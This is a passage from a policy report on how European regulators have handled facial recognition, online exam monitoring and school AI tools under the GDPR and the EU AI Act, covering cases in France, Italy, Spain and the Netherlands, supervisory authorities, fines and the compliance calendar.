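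CNIL gave its opinion on the planned facial recognition gates at lycée entrances on 17 October 2019, according to Michel-Brassart's parliamentary question *Décision de la CNIL sur la reconnaissance faciale*. AFP's *La Cnil s'oppose à la reconnaissance faciale à l'entrée des lycées* (2019) reported that CNIL considered the gates neither necessary nor proportionate for pupils who were mostly minors, when the only aim was to make entry smoother and safer. The schools were still waiting for CNIL's approval, so the gates were not yet running.

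In February 2020, the Administrative Court of Marseille struck down the regional council's decision in a case brought by La Quadrature du Net, according to Biometric Update's *French high court rules against biometric facial recognition use in high schools*. Despite the headline, it was a court of first instance. The court held that the decision belonged to the schools, not the region, and that pupils could not consent freely because they were under a school's authority.

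CNIL gave its opinion almost two years after the region's letter. The region had asked before the GDPR set a time limit for such advice, which partly excuses the delay. But CNIL had no urgent reason to respond while the schools waited, and the delay harmed no pupil.

### Italy: a large fine, then a second university

When the pandemic moved written exams online, Bocconi, a private university in Milan, bought two products from the American company Respondus. *No biometric surveillance for Italian students during exams*, by the campaign group Reclaim Your Face, describes one as blocking other programs on the student's computer and the other, Respondus Monitor, as checking the person in front of the screen. After a student complained, the Italian regulator fined the university €200,000 on 16 September 2021. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists breaches of several rules, including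 those on legal basis, information for students, impact assessment and transfers of data abroad.

The regulator also banned Bocconi from processing students' biometric data any further, profiling students or sending such data to the United States, according to the law firm Portolano Cavallo's *The Italian Data Protection Authority fines Italian university Bocconi for unlawful processing*. The firm thought the regulator's understanding of "biometric data" and "profiling" was debatable. But Italy's Court of Cassation confirmed the decision in May 2024, according to Garante's *Provvedimento del 29 gennaio 2026* (2026), the regulator's next major decision on facial recognition in higher education.

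That decision concerned eCampus, an online university with almost 50,000 students. In spring 2024, two and a half years after the Bocconi fine, eCampus began checking students' faces in an online teacher-qualification course with 400 to 500 people in each class. Students registered a photo of their face and an identity document. The teacher could start a check at any moment during a lesson. Students then took a webcam picture, which the software compared with the registered photo.

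The university pointed to guidelines from the national evaluation agency, which required online courses to verify attendance. The Garante replied that the guidelines did not mention biometric checks and that such guidelines could not authorise them in any case. It also rejected consent as a justification, because students who refused could not take the course. The university argued that students could enrol with a competitor instead, but the availability of other providers does not make consent freely given.

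eCampus first told the regulator that it saw no high risk and so had not written a DPIA. Later it submitted one, a spreadsheet with no certain date and no signature, which the regulator did not accept as proof that the assessment predated the end of the processing. The university stopped using the system on 11 November 2024, during the investigation. The fine of €50,000 came more than fourteen months later, and the regulator ordered nothing else because there was nothing left to stop.

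The regulator's questions may therefore have had more effect than its fine. The Bocconi fine also did little to deter another Italian university, which made the same mistake about consent.

### Spain: from advice in 2020 to €650,000

Spain's data protection authority, AEPD (2020), answered a question about facial recognition in online exams during the first months of the pandemic. According to Identity Week's *Spanish data protection authority publishes paper on face recognition*, relying on students' consent would require offering them an alternative, such as identification in person. Universities therefore knew the main condition from the start.

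Between December 2021 and March 2022, a student association and 11 other complainants wrote to Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, about identity checks at the International University of La Rioja. That same winter, the Open University of Catalonia, which reported 75,024 students in total, held its first online exams with facial recognition. According to the decision by Catalonia's regulator, APDCAT, students could ask for a manual check but had to justify the request. APDCAT fined the Open University of Catalonia because it had no adequate legal basis, according to the law firm Letslaw's *Facial recognition EDPB resolves the dispute between AEPD and APDCAT*.

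The two Spanish regulators had disagreed about whether comparing a face with one stored template, rather than searching for it among many, counts as processing specially protected data. The European Data Protection Board settled the question by treating both as such processing. This affects exams because the software usually only needs to confirm that the candidate is the registered student.

The Valencian International University received the largest fine. According to Privacy International's *Spain bans facial recognition for online exams*, its software analysed students' faces throughout the exam, recorded their screens and detected running programs, and a second camera scanned the room for other people and forbidden material. The university said it pseudonymised the data and deleted them quickly, but conceded that the risk to students was high.

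The AEPD held that consent was invalid because the software was the only way to take the online exams. Press coverage of the decision began on 3 June 2025, according to OECD's *AEPD Bans AI-Based Facial Recognition for Online University Exams in Spain* (2025), and MLex's *Spanish University fined €650,000 for data protection violations* (2025) reported the total in November. The €650,000 consisted of fines of €300,000 and €350,000, but the headline of ANECA's *Data Protection Authority fines university €750,000 for its use of biometric data* (2026) gives a higher figure.

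The response of ANECA, the agency that accredits many Spanish degrees, may matter more than the fine. ANECA now checks that universities follow the AEPD's decision. For degrees that use biometric tools, it also requires proof that the university has registered a fundamental rights impact assessment with Spain's AI supervisor. The AI Act will not require that assessment until December 2027. A university can absorb a fine more easily than the loss of accreditation, and ANECA checks every university that applies, without waiting for a student to complain.

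The Spanish regulator has since softened its position on a related use, biometric access to premises, in a guide published on 3 December 2026 (AEPD, 2026). According to El Derecho's *La AEPD publica una nueva guía sobre el tratamiento de datos biométricos* (2026), the existence of a card or code does not by itself make a biometric system unnecessary, and explicit consent can be enough if people have a real alternative. In some sectors, however, consent is not enough and a specific law is needed. A Spanish school that wanted gates like those in Nice would still have to show that pupils, who depend on it, could consent freely, but it would have a stronger case than the French region had.

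### The Netherlands: two cases that universities largely won

Student councils at the University of Amsterdam went to court to stop the university from using the exam monitoring software Proctorio. The Amsterdam District Court ruled for the university in June 2020, and the appeal court agreed a year later. The university relied on its public task rather than on consent, arguing that it needed the software to hold exams while the pandemic kept students at home. The court accepted this, and also accepted that the software, as the university used it, did not process biometric data to identify students.

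Proctorio recorded students in their bedrooms, so most of them would have found it at least as intrusive as the Swedish camera. The university won because of its legal basis, the emergency and the absence of biometric identification. The Spanish and Italian universities, which had relied on consent and biometrics, lost their cases.

The other Dutch case concerned whether the software worked equally well for everyone. Robin Pocornie, a student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, said Proctorio failed to detect her face until she shone a lamp on it, and attributed this to her dark skin. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, issued a preliminary decision that there was enough evidence to presume discrimination, leaving the university to disprove it. *From data subjects to data suspects*, a journal article on disputes over exam monitoring, notes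 that this was the first such decision in the Netherlands.

In October 2023 the Institute concluded that the university had disproved the presumption of discrimination with data from the student's exam sessions. It did find that the university had discriminated against her by handling her complaint carelessly. The final decision therefore cleared the software's use in her exams without establishing that the software detects all faces equally well.

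None of the fines described above was based on that question. Skellefteå's own project document warned that headscarves or other headwear could make identification fail. The regulator quoted the warning but decided the case on other grounds. Under the AI Act, someone bringing a complaint like Pocornie's should have more evidence, if an authority obtains the bias tests and automatic logs from the provider.

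### Are regulators faster and firmer with intrusive tools?

The table compares the cases. The last column counts from first use, or from the closest date available.

| Case | System | People | Main legal ground | Result | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skellefteå, 2019 | Facial recognition for attendance | 22 pupils | Invalid consent, disproportionate, no adequate DPIA | SEK 200,000 and a warning | 8 to 11 months |
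| Nice and Marseille, 2019 and 2020 | Facial recognition at school gates | About 100 volunteers planned | Not necessary or proportionate | Negative opinion; court annulled the trial | Before use; two years from the request for advice |
| University of Amsterdam, 2020 | Exam monitoring | Students in online exams | Public task accepted | Use allowed | A few months |
| Bocconi, 2021 | Exam monitoring | Students in online written exams | No legal basis for biometric data | €200,000 and a ban | Up to about 18 months |
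| Valencian International University, 2025 | Exam monitoring with continuous face checks | Students in online exams | Invalid consent, no legal basis | €650,000 | Case number from 2024, decision by June 2025 |
| eCampus, 2026 | Face checks for attendance | Classes of 400 to 500 | No legal basis, no DPIA in time | €50,000 | About 22 months |

The cases support the idea that regulators act more firmly on a single intrusive use. All except Amsterdam ended in a refusal or a fine, and the Bocconi and Skellefteå decisions survived in court. No authority gave a school months of extra time to fix a face recognition system, as the Danish regulator did with Chromebooks. Teachers can take a register by hand, so a school can stop using the tool with little disruption. Skellefteå was fined about as much for monitoring 22 pupils over three weeks as Iceland's Kópavogur was for using Google's suite in all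 its elementary schools.

The claim that regulators act faster on facial recognition and exam monitoring than on cloud services is much weaker. Only the Swedish decision was clearly quicker than the cloud cases. The Austrian regulator took 16 months from complaint to decision on pupils' access to Microsoft's data, and Denmark took 21 months to reach its first Chromebook decision, about as long as the eCampus case took. The Spanish regulator had received complaints about exam checks at a different institution more than three years before it sanctioned the Valencian university.

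Some cases began because the technology was visible. Journalists noticed the Swedish camera, and students can see a webcam, whereas the Austrian ministry never noticed a cookie. But the special protection of biometric data explains the outcomes better, since Proctorio was just as visible and a court allowed it. An essay grader does not need biometric data. The firm decisions in these cases are therefore good evidence of how regulators will treat exam monitoring that recognises faces, but poor evidence for grading or admissions software, where a regulator will again have to investigate how the product works.

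Published decisions also make regulators look firmer than they are, because complaints closed without action rarely make the news. A fair test would take all the complaints about exam monitoring and classroom suites that a few regulators received in the same years, including those they dismissed, and compare how long the two kinds took and how they ended. The complaints about La Rioja would be a good place to start.

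### The suppliers were not sanctioned

In all these cases the regulator acted against the school, the university or the public body behind them. The Swedish decision is addressed only to the school board, although the board had relied on information from Tieto. Bocconi was fined for its use of Respondus, and the published eCampus decision does not name the company that sold the face recognition system. The Bocconi ban could lose Respondus a customer, but it did not require Respondus to change the product for anyone else. None of these decisions went as far against a supplier as Austria's orders to Microsoft.

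Regulators acted against the institutions rather than the suppliers more because of the roles the GDPR assigns than because of any reluctance to confront companies. The institutions chose to scan faces, and the suppliers processed the data for them. Regulators also didn't need a supplier's help to end the infringement, since the school could switch the tool off.

The AI Act should change enforcement most for exam monitoring, because the provider will have its own duties regardless of who buys the product. An authority could then act against one provider instead of fining universities one by one.

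### Which uses the AI Act would cover

The EU AI Act lists exam monitoring as one of four high-risk uses in education, but not facial recognition for attendance checks or at school gates. Those uses can still fall under the separate entry for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a database.

| Use | Probable status | Reason |
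|---|---|---|
| Software that watches online exams for cheating, as in Valencia | High-risk | Monitors students and detects prohibited behaviour during tests |
| A browser that only blocks other programs | Outside the high-risk rules | Usually follows fixed rules and is not AI |
| A camera that recognises pupils as they walk into class, as in Skellefteå | Probably high-risk | Identifies people among a registered group without their active involvement |
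| Facial recognition at a school gate | Depends on the design | High-risk if it searches a database as pupils walk past; not if it only confirms the holder of a card |
| Webcam checks that a student is the registered participant, as at eCampus | Probably not high-risk | Confirms one person's identity, outside a test |
| Software that tracks where a candidate looks, to detect notes | High-risk | Detects behaviour, not emotion |
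| Software that infers from a candidate's face that they are nervous | Banned | Infers emotions in education |

The AI Act would not ban any of the systems that led to fines merely for recognising faces, because its ban on live facial recognition in public spaces applies to law enforcement, not schools.

eCampus was fined under the GDPR for a system that the AI Act would probably leave outside its high-risk rules. A school that checks only the AI Act's list could conclude that face checks for attendance are allowed and repeat eCampus's mistake. With exam monitoring, a school could instead rely on a CE mark, which would not supply the specific law that the AEPD considers necessary for exam surveillance by facial recognition.

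### Enforcement of the ban on inferring emotions

The ban has applied since February 2025, so it could have produced the first school cases under the AI Act itself. The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, has said the most about it. It announced in its September 2025 newsletter, *Boletín Informativo Nº37*, that it could already act against banned AI systems that process personal data (AEPD, 2025). It also told schools, in a guide of 30 November 2026, that emotion recognition of pupils is prohibited (AEPD, 2026). Neither document is a sanction against a school or supplier.

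A data protection authority could use the GDPR to stop a school from using software that reads emotions from pupils' faces, without waiting for a case under the AI Act. The software processes personal data, and a school would struggle to show a legal basis for doing something the AI Act forbids. Because the decision might never appear in a list of AI Act cases, any count of enforcement has to include GDPR decisions too.

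Companies may also have removed such functions without being told to. A supplier could drop stress or attention scoring from its exam monitoring product in Europe, and no regulator's decision would record the change. Comparing suppliers' product descriptions from before and after February 2025 would show whether that happened. The clearest proof that authorities enforce the ban would be a published order that identifies the software and what it inferred about pupils, and requires the supplier to withdraw it.

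## Who will supervise schools' AI, and what a complaint or a fine can do

The Danish Chromebook case and the Austrian case over a pupil's access to her data each began with a father's complaint. Both fathers used a right that the GDPR gives to everyone whose data an organisation processes. The AI Act also lets parents complain, but it entitles them to much less in return, and in many countries they will have to write to an authority that has never dealt with schools.

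### What a parent can demand under each law

Under the GDPR, the data protection authority must handle a complaint, investigate it as far as appropriate and tell the complainant the outcome. The complainant can take the authority to court if it does not handle the complaint, gives no update for three months, or makes a decision the complainant disagrees with. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that judges must review the substance of such decisions in full. The authority keeps some discretion over the remedy. In September 2024 the Court held that an authority need not issue an order or a fine if the controller has already put the matter right.

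Article 85 of the AI Act, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is wider in that anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to a market surveillance authority, including a teachers' union or a rival company as well as a parent. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and follow its own procedures. It has no deadline and no duty to report the outcome, and no specific provision allows a complainant to sue it for doing nothing. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* nevertheless describes individual complaints as "an essential contribution" to enforcement.

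Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a school bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The school must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The GDPR's comparable right covers decisions made entirely or almost entirely by software. Article 86 therefore helps most where a teacher has approved a mark that the software proposed, which will be the usual arrangement.

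| | GDPR complaint | AI Act complaint | AI Act explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The person whose data is involved | Anyone | The person whom the decision affects |
| Who must respond | Data protection authority | Market surveillance authority | The school |
| What they must do | Investigate as appropriate and report the outcome | Take the complaint into account | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
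| If nothing happens | Court, after three months | Whatever national law offers | Complaint to an authority, or national courts |

The rights to complain (Article 85) and to get an explanation (Article 86) have applied since August 2026, as the AI Omnibus did not postpone them. A parent can already complain about software that infers pupils' emotions, because the ban on such software is in force. A pupil probably cannot demand an explanation of a mark yet, because the rules that classify grading tools as high-risk only apply from December 2027.

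Suppose that in 2028 Jesper Graugaard complained that grading software had marked his son down unfairly. Denmark's data protection authority would have to give him an answer about the use of his son's data, although its first Chromebook decision took 21 months. The market surveillance authority might order the company to fix the software for every school in Denmark, or it might take no action, and the AI Act would give him no right to be told which. He would do best to complain to both authorities. Neither would correct the mark, which he would have to appeal through the school.

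The weaker right to complain has the advantage of leaving regulators more time for cases that affect many people. Norway's Datatilsynet, which must deal with every complaint, reports that it now has less time for such cases. Individual complaints roughly tripled between 2022 and 2025, while its decisions on corrective measures and sanctions fell from 54 to 36 a year. AI tools now write some of the complaints, citing many laws of doubtful relevance and making it hard to establish what happened. The authority received four of these in May 2024 and 54 in May 2025.

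A market surveillance authority can set such letters aside and choose to investigate the product that harms the most pupils. But an authority with that freedom might well have passed over the Chromebook complaint, which looked minor in 2019, when it concerned one boy's name on YouTube.

### Which authorities governments have chosen

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities under the AI Act, and most missed the deadline. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, nine countries had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves outside assessors, by 17 June 2026. They were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another twelve had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had appointed nobody. Germany's law followed in July.

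The Commission's public list is less complete. In March the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that it had contact points for eight of the 27 countries. After the AI Omnibus took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum still named only eight, three of them provisional. Denmark was not among the eight, although its law had been in force for a year. A parent who checks the list may wrongly conclude that the right office does not exist.

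| Country | Main supervisor of AI | Role of the data protection authority in AI supervision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Agency for Digital Government | Also a market surveillance authority | In force since August 2025 |
| Austria | None; the broadcasting and telecoms regulator runs an advice desk | Not settled | No appointment by June 2026 |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency, but state authorities for public schools | Depends on each state | In force since July 2026 |
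| Netherlands | Ten authorities for different sectors | Coordinates jointly with the digital infrastructure inspectorate | Draft of April 2026 |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Not the AI Act's market surveillance authority | In force since October 2025 |
| Luxembourg | National Commission for Data Protection | Is the main supervisor | Draft of December 2024 |

Few governments have put data protection authorities in charge of supervising AI, although Anu Talus of the European Data Protection Board sees them as having a head start. In eleven EU countries, the government has chosen or proposed a communications regulator as the main supervisor or contact point, or is expected to. These regulators understand networks and equipment, and some have taken products off the market, but most have never had to judge whether a school may process a child's data. A parent complaining about AI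 in an Austrian school would probably write to a different authority from the one that ruled against Microsoft.

Supervision is also split among several bodies in two thirds of the 30 European countries mapped in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026). Ireland has 15 such bodies, and its government said in September 2025 that it was among the few ready to enforce the law (Euronews, 2025). Splitting the work lets each authority keep to a field it knows. But few countries have a regulator for education software, so an authority is more likely to treat a grading tool as somebody else's responsibility.

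#### Access for equality bodies and data protection authorities

Data protection authorities and equality bodies have a supporting role under Article 77. Every EU country has named the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, from one in Hungary and Latvia to 20 in Germany, Belgium and Spain. If these bodies need documentation that the AI Act requires, they can ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the company or the school where necessary. If the documents are not enough, they can ask the same authority to organise a technical test.

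An equality body handling a case like Robin Pocornie's, which depended on the university's data from her own exam sessions, could use this route to request the supplier's bias tests for all groups of students.

The AI Omnibus made this route more indirect. The European Parliament and Council specified that requests go to the market surveillance authority, which must respond "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. Bodies that can already question a company directly keep that power, so a data protection authority can still use the GDPR. An equality body with weak powers of its own must rely on the market surveillance authority.

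### How German regulators came to disagree about Microsoft 365

When many authorities supervise the same product, they can reach different conclusions, as they have in Germany. Each German state has its own data protection commissioner, who supervises the state's public schools. The commissioners' joint conference found against Microsoft 365 in 2022, but Hesse's commissioner took a more favourable view in 2025.

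Part of this difference reflects changes over time rather than disagreement. By the time Hesse's commissioner revisited the conference's objections with Microsoft, the contract had changed, Microsoft had moved more of its processing of European customers' data into the EU, and the Commission had approved a new framework for data transfers to the United States. Hesse's approval is also conditional. Each organisation must still configure the product properly and document its own use, so a school cannot cite the Hessian report in place of a DPIA.

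The positions were still hard to reconcile in November 2025, the month of the Hessian report. According to News4teachers' *Schulministerium bietet mit Microsoft KI-Schulung für Lehrer an* (2025), the schools ministry in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, was offering teachers AI training with Microsoft while the state's data protection commissioner was cautioning schools about the company's products. Schools in Hesse, by contrast, had a regulator's report that supported using the same software.

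The joint conference's findings do not bind its members, so nobody could force the commissioners to agree. HBDI's *10 Vorschläge zur Modernisierung der Datenschutzaufsicht* (2026), a paper on the Hessian regulator's website, proposes binding coordination to make interpretation uniform while keeping supervision in the regions. That would probably have prevented the split, but it might also have stopped Hesse from reassessing the product until a majority agreed.

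Germany's AI law recreates some of the same conditions. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) makes the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) the general supervisor. But when the states' public bodies, including public schools, use AI, the authorities designated by state law are responsible. An earlier draft gave this task to the federal agency, and the Weizenbaum-Institut, a research institute in Berlin, reported doubts about whether that draft was constitutional.

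The KI Bundesverband's *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026), a guide from the German AI industry association, warned that a company making AI for schools might have to deal with 16 state authorities. This probably overstates the legal problem. The clause on state supervision covers cases in which a public body uses, supplies or puts into service an AI system, so a private company that sells a grading tool should still answer to the federal agency for the tool's design. The warning is still fair in practice, because a tool sells badly in a state whose authority objects to how schools use it. The law sets up a coordination centre at the federal agency to work towards uniform answers, but the centre cannot impose them.

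Parents will at least have one place to send complaints. The federal agency accepts complaints about any breach of the AI Act, forwards those that belong with another authority, and must tell the complainant which market surveillance authority now has the case. This is more than Article 85 requires, but it still doesn't guarantee a decision.

### Google's and Microsoft's tools may have different supervisors

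Since August 2026, national authorities have had no power to supervise the design of some of the most important classroom products. The AI Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or one from the same corporate group. There are exceptions for critical infrastructure, courts, and certain systems of police, border and financial bodies, but not for education. The AI Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms such as YouTube.

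National authorities still supervise schools in all these cases, because the AI Office has power over a user only if that user belongs to the same group as the provider.

| Product | Who supervises the company | Who supervises the school |
|---|---|---|
| Google essay marker built on Google's Gemini model | AI Office | National authority |
| Microsoft essay marker built on an OpenAI model | National authorities | National authority |
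| Microsoft essay marker built on Microsoft's own model | AI Office | National authority |
| A small company's essay marker built on another company's model | National authorities | National authority |
| Exam monitoring software without a general-purpose model | National authorities | National authority |

Which authority supervises Microsoft's product thus depends on a technical choice that a school would hardly notice. OpenAI is a separate company, although Microsoft is a large shareholder. If Microsoft replaced OpenAI's model with its own in an update, responsibility would move from national authorities to the European Commission, perhaps in the middle of an investigation. The text does not settle which authority would be responsible for a product that uses both companies' models.

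A national authority that suspects a fault in Google's essay marker can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must reply within four months, saying whether it will act and, if not, why. It can also act on a complaint from a member of the public, such as a parent, but the four-month deadline does not apply to those complaints.

If the AI Office acts, it can demand information, inspect a company's offices, order access to the system and make the company's promises legally binding. It must publish its decisions on breaches and binding promises, with the names of the parties. If a company delays, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €41 million a day for a company with annual turnover of €300 billion.

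This arrangement removes the jurisdictional argument Microsoft made in Austria about its Irish subsidiary. It also removes the option of a national regulator acting alone against the American parent company, as Austria's did under the GDPR. Under the AI Act, Google's essay marker will have a strong supervisor or none, depending on the priority the AI Office gives schools. EU legislators wrote that the office should have adequate resources, but made this subject to the ordinary budget procedure. The GDPR still covers the pupils' data, so a national data protection authority could still stop a school from feeding essays into the tool.

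### Staff and money

Germany's figures give an idea of the size of national AI supervision. The government's bill, published by the Bundestag, estimated that the Federal Network Agency would need 33.2 specialist posts and 9.8 support posts. The Nationaler Normenkontrollrat (2026), which independently checks the cost of federal legislation, put the yearly administrative cost at about €15.9 million for the federal government and €33.1 million for the states. Divided equally, the states' share is about €2 million each, for AI in every sector and not only in schools.

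Norway's data protection authority had 65 employees and a budget of NOK 87 million in 2025, for a country with about a fifteenth of Germany's population. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, and German financial and product authorities will do some of the AI work. But Germany's 43 posts must cover recruitment software, credit, insurance, education and much else. An agency of that size can investigate a few school products thoroughly but cannot examine every grading tool on the market, so its choice of products will matter more than its formal powers.

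### Fines on companies and on public bodies

The AI Act sets three ceilings for fines. The higher figure in each row applies to larger companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. For the last two rows, the AI Omnibus extended the lower figure to firms slightly above that size, with fewer than 750 employees.

| Infringement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned system, such as one that infers pupils' emotions | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
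| Breaching the duties of providers or deployers of high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

The percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million in the first two rows and €750 million in the third. A company with €300 billion in sales could in theory pay €9 billion over a faulty essay marker, while a small exam software firm with €4 million in sales could pay at most €120,000. The GDPR's highest ceiling, €20 million or 4%, is above the AI Act's ceiling for high-risk systems. Past GDPR fines on schools and universities were far below the GDPR ceiling, so the AI Act's ceilings are a poor forecast of actual fines.

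Public schools may not have to pay fines, because the GDPR and the AI Act both let each country decide whether and to what extent to fine public bodies. Countries have made different choices under the GDPR.

| Country | Can the regulator or a court fine a public school or its municipality under the GDPR? |
|---|---|
| Denmark | Yes; a court normally sets the fine after the regulator reports the case to the police |
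| Austria | No |
| Germany | Generally no, under federal and state law |
| Sweden | Yes, up to SEK 10 million |
| Spain | No; the regulator declares the infringement and can order measures |
| Ireland | Yes, up to €1 million in most cases |

Under Spain's rule, the Valencian International University could be fined €650,000 over its exam monitoring because it is private. A public university using the same software would have received a declaration and an order to stop. In Austria, the school and the ministry in the Microsoft case received orders, but they could not have been fined however serious the breach.

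Governments that exempted their schools from GDPR fines will probably do the same under the AI Act, for the same reason. A fine would move money from one public budget to another and leave less for teaching. The exemption does less harm under the AI Act, because the company that designs a faulty system can be fined directly. It still matters for duties that only the school can carry out, such as training teachers to check the system's marks. To enforce those duties, an authority in Austria or Germany will have to rely on orders and publicity.

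A less obvious gap is that the AI Act's list of breaches that carry the €15 million ceiling omits Article 27, which requires a fundamental rights impact assessment. The list does include the deployer's general duties in Article 26. The AI Omnibus added other duties to the list but not this one. It also let the AI Office fine companies for breaching any provision, but the AI Office does not supervise schools. A country can still punish a missing assessment under its own penalty rules. If it does not, municipalities will risk less by neglecting the assessment than by neglecting most other duties, and it seems to be the duty they are most likely to neglect.

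### Will market surveillance do better?

The argument for optimism rests on the new authorities' powers over products. They can demand the provider's documentation and data sets, and its source code under stricter conditions. If they find that a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, they give the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does not comply, they can ban the system in their country and inform the other countries. Unless another country or the Commission objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and every country must restrict the product as well. If there is an objection, the Commission decides.

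Nothing in the school cases worked like this. Even Austria's order to Microsoft on tracking protected only one pupil.

The case of a talking doll gives some idea of how well such powers work. In February 2017 Germany's Federal Network Agency, which now supervises AI, banned My Friend Cayla, a doll with a microphone and an insecure wireless connection. The agency used a German law against disguised listening devices, and told shops to stop selling the doll and parents to destroy it. The ban came about ten weeks after Norway's consumer council had published its concerns. The French data protection regulator sent the doll's maker a formal notice in December 2017, ten months after the German ban. In this case a product ban came faster than action under data protection law, and it covered every buyer in the country.

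Large companies also respond to such orders. In September 2023 France's radio frequency agency told Apple to stop selling the iPhone 12 because a test had measured radiation above the EU limit. Apple disputed the result but issued a software update within weeks. That was far quicker than any change Google or Microsoft made for schools. But the phone had been on sale for almost three years before the agency acted, and Apple at first limited the update to France.

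European authorities approved Volkswagen diesel cars whose software recognised a laboratory test and reduced emissions only during the test. Researchers in the United States found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, and the American regulator made it public in 2015. The European authorities had powers and documents, but did not test the cars in ordinary use. An authority that reads the supplier's accuracy figures for a grading tool, but never runs real pupils' essays through it, could make the same mistake even if the supplier is honest.

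The doll and the phone were also easier cases than essay-marking software will be, because the agencies could point to a hidden microphone or a reading above a fixed limit. No law sets how large a difference in marks between native speakers and second-language pupils is acceptable, and the technical standards that might help are late. Market surveillance will therefore probably work better than GDPR enforcement has where the fault is plain, such as an unregistered system, missing documentation or software that infers emotions. In cases of biased marking, an authority will first have to argue with the supplier about what counts as a fault, much as Denmark's regulator argued with the municipalities about what counted as a permitted purpose.

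## How long compliance takes: the school cases against the AI Act's calendar

An authority that has to argue with a supplier about what counts as a fault will need more time than one that measures a phone's radiation. The school cases show how long such arguments have taken under the GDPR. Together with the AI Act's calendar, they give a rough idea of when a grading tool might change after a parent complains about it.

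### Intervals in the school cases

| Case | Complaint to first decision | First order to a change in the supplier's terms | First assessment to verified fix | Still open on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Chromebooks | 21 months (December 2019 to September 2021) | About 33 months (September 2021 to June 2024) | No published technical check | No appeal known |
| Austria, pupil's access to her data | 16 months (June 2024 to October 2025) | No change known | None | Since November 2025, with no ruling in noyb's log |
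| Austria, tracking cookies | Between 19 and 20 months (June 2024 to January 2026) | No change known | None | No appeal recorded by March 2026 |
| Netherlands, Google Workspace | No complaint | No order; 38 days from the regulator's advice to an agreement | Almost four years (mid-2020 to June 2024) | No appeal |
| Netherlands, Microsoft 365 Copilot | No complaint | No order | Nine months to remove the high risks; two medium ones remain | No appeal |

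The Danish case took more than six years from the complaint to the latest decision, in January 2026. The boy whose name appeared on YouTube was eight when the case began and 14 or 15 at the time of that decision.

The 33 months between the first Danish order and Google's concession divide roughly as follows. Helsingør spent two months writing its assessment, and the regulator spent eight months reviewing it before imposing the ban. The ban and the orders to the other municipalities took up four months. KL then needed eight months to complete its answer, and the regulator took seven to decide. Google conceded about four months later. In total, the regulator spent 15 of the 33 months reading and deciding, and the municipalities spent ten writing.

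The AI Act could shorten the time spent preparing documentation, since a provider must have it ready before selling a high-risk system. Nobody would have to spend eight months finding out which company does what. The Act does nothing to speed up an authority's review of the documentation, which depends on staff.

In the Netherlands, about three quarters of the wait came after the agreement with Google. The talks lasted 12 months, Google then took 23 months to deliver what it had agreed to, and the final checks took 12 more.

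Appeals add a delay that complainants cannot control. The Swedish school board lost its appeal over facial recognition 22 months after the regulator's decision, and Bocconi's case took 32 months to reach a final ruling in Italy's highest court. If Microsoft's appeal took as long, the Austrian courts would rule between August 2027 and June 2028, so when the AI Act's duties begin, schools may not know whether the American parent company is a controller.

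### The calendar and how it moved

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026, two years after it entered into force, as the start of the high-risk duties in education. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a movable date. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an analysis by the law firm Kennedys, explains that the duties for listed uses such as grading would have begun six months after the Commission decided that enough support for compliance existed, and on 2 December 2027 at the latest.

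A movable start date would have been hard on schools, which plan by the school year. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* noted that companies also could not know whether the amendment would pass before the original date. Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2026, about five weeks before that date, and it entered into force six days before. Legislators replaced the movable start with a fixed one on 2 December 2027, the latest date the proposal had allowed.

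In the final text, the European Parliament and the Council say they postponed the duties mainly because technical standards, other guidance and the national authorities were not ready on time. They considered that keeping the original date would have put the effective application of the duties at risk and raised costs too much. They also tell the Commission to have the supporting measures in place in time to avoid further delays.

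| Date | What happens for schools and their suppliers |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on inferring pupils' emotions begins |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act applies; the original date for high-risk duties in education |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance on how providers should monitor systems after sale |
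| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for new and significantly changed systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities must also comply |

The Commission's final guidelines on high-risk systems are due by 1 August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A municipality that wants new software for the 2027/28 school year will probably choose it in spring 2027, so it will have to rely on the May 2026 draft to judge whether adaptive tutoring is high-risk.

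#### Why the standards are late

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists it, the law presumes that a company following it meets the duties it covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but they then have to show that their own method meets those duties.

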